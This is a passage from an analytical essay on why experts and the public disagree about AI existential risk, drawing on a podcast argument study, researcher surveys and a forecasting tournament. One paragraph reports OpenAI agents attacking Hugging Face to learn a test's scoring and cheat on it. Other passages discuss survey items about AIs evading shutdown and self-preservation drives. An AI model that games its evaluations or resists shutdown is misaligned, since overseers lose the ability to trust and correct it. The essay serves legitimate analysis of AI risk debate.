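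A resignation is stronger evidence because the person gives something up. The last two rows differ because of how the listener learned of the resignation. In the second row, she already had a particular employee in mind, say the head of a safety team, and learned that this person had resigned. In the third row, she learned only that somebody had. If each of the 1,000 employees has a 0.2 per cent chance of resigning with such a warning even when there is no danger, the chance that none of them does is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5 per cent. At least one resignation is therefore about 86.5 per cent likely in a safe company. If the danger is real and each employee is ten times as likely to resign, at least one resignation is practically certain. The ratio of the two probabilities is 100 divided by 86.5, or about 1.16.

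Most people who read about Jacob Coxon in September 2026 had never heard of him, so knowing only that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning put them closer to the third row than to the second. If his reasons included something specific that he had seen and others could check, a listener should weigh that as evidence separately from his resignation.

Knowing how many employees had resigned would help her more than knowing that one had. In this example, a safe company would lose about two employees in this way and a dangerous one about twenty. If she learned that exactly two had gone, she should be much less worried than at the start, and her estimate would rise above 10 per cent only if at least eight had gone. The calculation assumes that employees all decide independently, know enough to judge and are free to speak, but colleagues who talk to one another don't decide independently.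 Journalists report the person who leaves with a warning and rarely count the people who looked at the same evidence and stayed.

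## Interviews and expert surveys on where the two sides disagree

People who argue about AI may believe different facts, expect different futures or want different things, and knowing who profits from a warning doesn't show which. More evidence could settle a disagreement about facts but not one about what people want, so the kind of disagreement matters for public dialogue. Researchers have tried to identify it by analysing interviews and surveying experts.

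### Arguments on one podcast

The Lex Fridman Podcast consists of interviews, usually two or three hours long, and its guests have included many of the best-known people in the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the guests' reasoning about AI from nearly all of its first 493 episodes, which came out between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into five types:

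- *Factual* premises state what is or was the case. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put his P(doom) at 99 per cent, pointed out that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- *Forecasts* state what will happen. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that superintelligence would emerge gradually.
- *Causal* premises state what leads to what. LeCun argued that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does.
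- *Definitional* premises state what a term covers. Marc Andreessen argued that claims nobody can test are religious speculation, not science.
- *Evaluative* premises state what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that real human contact was preferable to contact with an AI.

Guests often left premises unspoken, so the models also supplied those an argument needed to make sense. The models classified 42.5 per cent of evaluative premises as unspoken, compared with about 9 per cent of factual ones.

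Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 per cent of these pairs as inconsistent. For each inconsistent pair, they listed the conflicting claims and marked each conflict as root or derivative. A disagreement is *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled another disagreement that it depends on, and otherwise it is a *root*. Suppose one person wants strict rules now because she expects superintelligence in three years, and another would wait because he expects it in thirty. Their disagreement about timing is a root, and their disagreement about rules is derivative.

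Guests state far more facts than forecasts, so facts have more chances to conflict. To account for this, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of the premises in the same arguments. The second figure in each cell below is the type's share of premises. This is the base rate, the share of root disagreements the type would have if every premise were equally likely to cause one.

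| Type of claim | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% vs 28.6% | 37.8% vs 29.0% | 42.3% vs 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% vs 10.7% | 47.8% vs 18.9% | 10.7% vs 12.1% |
| Current fact | 19.0% vs 38.6% | 7.5% vs 33.8% | 6.9% vs 34.2% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% vs 16.6% | 6.7% vs 15.8% | 33.4% vs 25.6% (derivatives included) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements but less than 40 per cent of the premises. Disagreements about current facts made up nearly a fifth of the total, about half what their base rate would suggest. Because the same argument appears in many pairs, the pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests. Even allowing for this, the lower ends of the 95 per cent intervals were 11 percentage points above the base rate for forecasts and 6 points above it for causal claims.

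The pessimists' most common explanation of how AI could become dangerous, given in some version by twelve guests, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans in them. Ten optimists answered that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near term. Others answered that AI would lack the drives that might make it dangerous because it is designed by people rather than produced by evolution. The near-term answer doesn't contradict a pessimist who is talking about the longer term, so two people can talk for an hour without addressing each other's main argument.

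In the debate on jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were only about forecasts. Optimists argued from history, in which automation had created jobs as well as destroyed them. Some pessimists replied that this pattern would break once machines could also do the thinking. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether displaced workers would find new work without government help. They also disagreed about values, since Altman thought the transition was desirable on balance and Dalio saw serious harm to social stability.

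The debate on AI companionship was different because, in three-quarters of the pairs, the optimist and the pessimist did not contradict each other. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that conversational AI could reduce loneliness. Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted whether comfort from a machine was the good she was trying to measure, and more data on loneliness could not settle that. Values seem to matter more in this debate than in the other two, but with only 65 opposing conclusions, Koçak and colleagues could not rule out that the excess over the base rate was due to chance.

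### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows what the method can do. Fridman interviewed them separately in 2024. LeCun, at the time an insider, concluded that the catastrophic risks were overstated and that gradual development would make them manageable. Yampolskiy, a critic, concluded that nobody could guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which they marked as roots:

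- LeCun forecast that engineers would first build systems about as smart as a cat and would add guardrails at each step up from there. Yampolskiy forecast systems that keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malevolent people.
- LeCun thought that if some AIs went rogue, people could use the good ones against them. Yampolskiy thought that an existential disaster would leave no second chance to do so.
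- LeCun said that countermeasures had followed every technological breakthrough in history. Yampolskiy denied that a record of recoverable mistakes applies to an unrecoverable one.

The models treated the other four as following from the first. LeCun said, for instance, that engineers could build in a rule such as "obey humans", and Yampolskiy replied that no verification method gives certainty. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining its design over decades, while Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

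Koçak and colleagues concluded that the two men share the value that matters, since both regard extinction as unacceptable, and that their disagreement comes down to three questions that people could research. This analysis is clearer than the two long interviews, but a reader of the two men's arguments might doubt both conclusions.

Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve slowly and still argue that no verification reaches certainty, so this disagreement looks more like a root one than one derived from the dispute over speed. His conclusion also does not clearly conflict with LeCun's. Airlines manage the risk of flying without any guarantee that no plane will ever crash, and LeCun could be right that the risk of AI is manageable while Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety. They would then differ over how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of value even for people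 who agree that extinction would be terrible.

### How far to trust the podcast study

All the evidence comes from one podcast, whose host chose the guests and mostly asked them about science and technology. Moral disagreements might come up more often elsewhere. Koçak and colleagues sorted arguments by whether they were optimistic, not by who employed the speaker. They found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, but did not compare insiders with critics as groups.

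Language models did nearly all the reading. Two worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. Two doctoral students then checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students didn't check how the models later sorted disagreements into types, and the percentages in the table depend on that sorting. The students also compared the arguments with model-written summaries, not with the recordings, and they had already used the same thirty summaries in an earlier, less successful check.

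Most of the paired speakers never debated each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that in a real exchange, clarification and concession might remove some disagreements and open others. Their five types also include no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence. When Andreessen said that warnings of extinction were untestable, he was rejecting a way of arguing, so Yudkowsky could not have answered him with another fact or forecast. Heidy Khlaaf's demand for quantifiable evidence raises the same problem.

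### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties because everyone answers the same questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

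The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that their owners could simply turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

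| Statement | Industry | Academic | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |
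| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Industry and academic respondents mostly agreed with each other and differed from the safety researchers. The three groups differed little over whether advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves, but far more over whether people could switch such systems off and whether existing methods lead to AGI. These larger disagreements are about causal claims and forecasts, as in the podcast study. Industry respondents were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, which doesn't fit the view that insiders don't care about safety.

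The survey is too small to be strong evidence, though. Field's percentages for his respondents' careers fit 86 people, not 111, which would mean that only 14 worked in industry and 8 in safety. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point.

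The abstract also misreports how many experts had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an advanced AI would pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, almost whatever its main goal was. Field wrote there that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of the idea, and probably more.

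### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field found that respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. He suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

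The evidence that people dismiss the risks of AI because they don't know the arguments is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Similarly, people who can explain a natal chart are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean other people disbelieve in it out of ignorance. Instrumental convergence may be a far better idea than astrology, but this kind of correlation can't show that.

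Self-selection adds to the problem, because most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship at which Field did the work, and people who join such a programme are usually worried before they arrive. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the 15 per cent of them who agreed that people can always turn AIs off would be four people. The seven safety researchers' average answer was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, the share among the other 19 would be roughly 21 per cent. That is still well below 41 per cent, so the link may be real, but it is weaker than it first appears.

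Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, three about technological dangers and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then asked for their views again. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that the readings had any effect. Five minutes of reading can do little to fix a lack of knowledge, but this was the only part of the survey in which he controlled what people learned, and its results do not support his explanation.

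A sceptic could also reverse the argument and say that the safety researchers were alarmed because they didn't understand the technology. They knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, particularly harder topics such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. But this inference would be no better than Field's. In any case, many respondents were neither ignorant nor indifferent. Seventy-seven per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought both.

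### Surveys of thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round, carried out in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent in 2023.

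The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2 per cent, the figure given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when fairly few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, only just enough to put the median there.

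A survey from the same year seems to point the other way. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6 per cent. Each researcher described in their own words the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, and misinformation accounted for 8.8 per cent.

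O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics that everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that four different wordings produced medians of 5 per cent or more. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that one odd wording produced the result, but Dietterich objected to the subject of the questions, which all four wordings share.

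The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent probability and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0 per cent, and for this reason Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, cautions that the 3 per cent figure "doesn’t tell the full story". A critic might tell an audience only that researchers see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an insider might say only that 3 per cent of them worry most about extinction. Both numbers are real, but either one alone would leave the audience with a distorted picture.

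Researchers in this survey were also divided by their forecasts. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype. Where researchers worked made less difference. Karanam found about 3 per cent of researchers in both universities and industry worried most about existential risk, although those in industry more often thought the public worried too much.

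Some apparent disagreements about the future may come from how the questions are worded. In AI Impacts' latest survey round, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years in the previous round. If a change of wording can move researchers' forecasts by half a century, two debaters whose dates differ by twenty years may be dating different events and not disagree at all.

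Experts can also take both present and future harms seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. When the experts assumed practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons. They also included unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power, which matter most to critics who distrust talk of extinction.

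Researchers' views on policy may have moved further since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Judging by AI Impacts' figures, many of them probably consider extinction unlikely but still think the danger is worth slowing down for.

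### Estimates from inside the labs

These surveys provide little evidence about the frontier labs. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents their staff, because it finds respondents through academic publications and the labs now publish less. Nobody seems to have put the question to a representative sample of lab employees.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon's warnings, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent and called that absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious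 of her because the lab pays her.

Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders hold alarming views, but not how common such views are among the engineers who build the products.

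Like other speakers' P(doom)s, these estimates aren't comparable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If Williams gave such measures a 50 per cent chance and thought they would remove nearly all the danger, his overall estimate would be about 35 per cent, lower than Irving's. A useful survey would draw staff at random from every team, keep their answers anonymous and give them all the same period and policy assumptions.

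### What a dialogue about forecasts and causes could settle

If the disagreement over existential risk is mainly about forecasts and causes, accusing opponents of not caring about human life, or of hating progress, doesn't address it. Each side should be able to say what it expects to happen in the next year or two, so that the other can check whether it does. LeCun's view implies that guardrails will keep pace as systems improve, while Yampolskiy's implies that they will increasingly fail. Koçak and colleagues think that research could narrow such disagreements, but they warn that people may first come to treat their positions as part of their identity. Agreement may be even less likely than this suggests, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that opponents' views barely converged even after weeks of argument.

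One obstacle is that people interpret new evidence through their causal beliefs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and to cheat on it. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool can say that the agents were pursuing the score their makers had set as their goal, and that better isolation would have stopped them. Someone who sees it as an uncontrollable agent can say that they adopted a dangerous subgoal nobody had given them, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Both can count the incident as support for their view unless they said beforehand what would count as evidence against it.

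Agreement on the probabilities wouldn't settle what to do, either. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. The two could easily debate P(doom) without discussing whether a worried researcher does more good inside a lab or outside it.

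## Experiments in which opponents argued for weeks

Most of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues compared never met, so nobody knows how they would have answered each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, has twice brought together people with opposing views of AI risk to argue for months, and found that very few changed their minds much.

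### The persuasion tournament

FRI's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurately forecasting short-term world events. FRI gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

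The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

Readers suggested innocent explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said people posted less and less as the tournament went on.

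### Two months with better conditions

FRI designed its second study to remove these excuses. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions or tests meant to settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025.

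FRI recruited 22 people. The eleven in the sceptical group had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. It began looking for them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

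FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had more to do because FRI asked them to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on how AI might transform the world, and other material on existential risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

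Participants argued mostly on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main dispute. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best of them into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

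### The estimates before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this strictly, as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
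| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group their views hardly changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. At the end, every concerned participant was still more worried than every sceptic.

The concerned group's estimates probably fell more because of the news than because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to react. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason. One of them went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because public attention to the problem had culminated in a statement by leading figures. This was presumably the *Statement on AI Risk*, which appeared the day before the study ended. Only one of the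 six cited anything like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but didn't argue, so nobody can say how much the discussion contributed.

The strict definition doesn't explain the gap either. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median answer was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

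### Whether they understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics did, namely that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for expecting it are mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned side's case almost as accurately, listing fast progress, the difficulty of *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and the incentives for labs to be careless.

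One concerned participant argued that survival, too, would require many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left this out. The omission matters because the argument answers the sceptics' main point. Someone who thinks that extinction requires a long chain of failures will multiply the probabilities of each and conclude that extinction is very unlikely, while someone who thinks that survival requires a long chain of successes will use the same method and conclude that extinction is likely. The real disagreement may be over which outcome requires the long chain, and a participant could summarise the other side's arguments without noticing this.

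Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and FRI didn't ask everyone directly whether they felt understood. Still, each side made its own case and answered most of the other side's arguments, so the study met the tests of standing and responsiveness better than almost any public debate could.

### How to score a crux

People often choose as a crux a dramatic event that would change their minds. FRI also wanted to know how likely the event was, because a question is of little use if the answer will almost certainly be no and that answer would change no one's mind.

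A forecaster's probabilities have to fit together. Suppose she puts catastrophe at 20 per cent, gives some event a 15 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 40 per cent if it did. Her present 20 per cent must be the average of her estimates in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If *x* is her estimate when the event doesn't happen,

0.20 = 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × *x*

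which makes *x* equal to 0.14/0.85, or about 16.5 per cent. FRI asked participants for the other three numbers and calculated this one for them.

The question's *value of information* is how far she should expect the answer to move her. FRI measures movement on a logarithmic scale, because it thinks that going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than going from 15 to 18. If she moves from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*, the size of the move is

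*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, a yes moves her by 0.0454 and a no by 0.0018. Weighting these by 0.15 and 0.85 gives the question a value of about 0.0083.

FRI interprets such a number by comparing it with the value of a perfect question, whose answer would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, a perfect question is worth 0.217, so this one has about 3.8 per cent of the maximum value. The same formula reproduces an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, in which a person at 20 per cent sees a 35 per cent chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28 per cent. That question's value is 0.0045, or 2.08 per cent of the maximum.

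The score in the first example is low even though the event would double her estimate, because the event probably won't happen, in which case she would lower her estimate by three and a half points. Some questions score zero because the answer wouldn't change the person's estimate. For example, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent, and the chance of a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least a hundred people at 15 per cent. Her estimate of catastrophe would have stayed at 3 per cent whether or not the attack happened.

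The arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently believe she has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would put the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1 per cent. So the sceptics' small expected changes are not in themselves evidence of stubbornness.

### The best cruxes

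The table gives each group's median answers to some of the most informative questions. "Risk" is the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
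| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| An AI deliberately swings a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median sceptic, the question about superforecasters had 1.15 per cent of the maximum value, and the one about alignment researchers had none. Gus, a sceptic, doubted that he should update just because the researchers had changed their minds: "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". Concerned participants gave the superforecasters some weight, but much less than they gave the alignment researchers.

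It is sensible to defer to people whose reasoning one trusts, since they may have learned something new. Rosenberg and colleagues think such deference is the likelier explanation, though they can't rule out social pressure. Either way, a speaker in a public debate may fail to persuade the other camp with an argument that would have worked if one of its members had made it.

In both groups, the answers to six questions would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk. The questions included whether American economic growth would average 4 per cent, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. People argue about all of these in public.

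The question in the table's first row did most to bring opponents together. The question was whether METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach that conclusion about the most advanced models by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the middle one of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Yael, a concerned participant, started at 22.9 per cent and Blake, a sceptic, at 0.2. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 and the gap would shrink to about 19.

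Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of a yes. They calculate that the answer should reduce the disagreement by 5.35 per cent, which they translate into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7. The figures apparently differ because they measured the percentage on their logarithmic scale. Either way, the best crux anyone found should narrow the gap by only about one point.

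Even that depends on whose odds one uses. Yael gave a yes a 31.5 per cent chance. On those odds the gap should not shrink at all, since on average she expects to stay where she is. On Blake's odds of 15 per cent it should shrink by almost two points, because he expects the evidence to bring her closer to him, much as the theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen predicts. So "convergence" here mostly means that the concerned participant will become less worried if nothing happens.

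Participants disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. FRI asked about the world economy growing by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43 per cent, and the sceptics 2 per cent. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that such AI would soon be dangerous. Both groups were split on this, so two people with the same P(doom) could change their estimates in opposite directions after seeing the same growth.

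### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
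| None of these disasters by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. (Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole period.) Both groups also thought that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

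The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might be the ones that matter, as with self-driving cars. Robots would lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to accumulate power. People might also develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost, a joint decision against it, or some other reason. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at about 20 per cent.

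Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and the apparent agreement partly reflects the wider list of disasters. Still, these sceptics didn't think that AI was harmless, contrary to a common picture of the dispute. One of them said that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". On that view, the two sides could agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability. They might still disagree about urgency, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 has less reason to slow AI down in this decade.

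### Why the groups did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other. Different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little, since answering any single question about that period would close only a small part of the gap. Different expectations for the longer term explained more, especially about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill them, and how well society would respond.

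Their last explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that humans drove to extinction on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

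Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this last difference meant. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. Relying on theory would then be a result of the position, not its cause. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their predictive record probably isn't good enough. This second point has some force, but superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows how well that skill extends to questions about 2100.

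Opponents in other fields also fail to persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields. About 34 per cent reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, often that both sides now better understood when each theory held. Those scholars could run an experiment and look at the result, whereas FRI's participants had no comparable result to examine because their main question concerned the year 2100.

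### What has happened since

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk is a poor fit for forecasting contests, because participants wait decades to learn whether they were right and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, allowing a first check of whether either side deserved more trust.

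Both sides had underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

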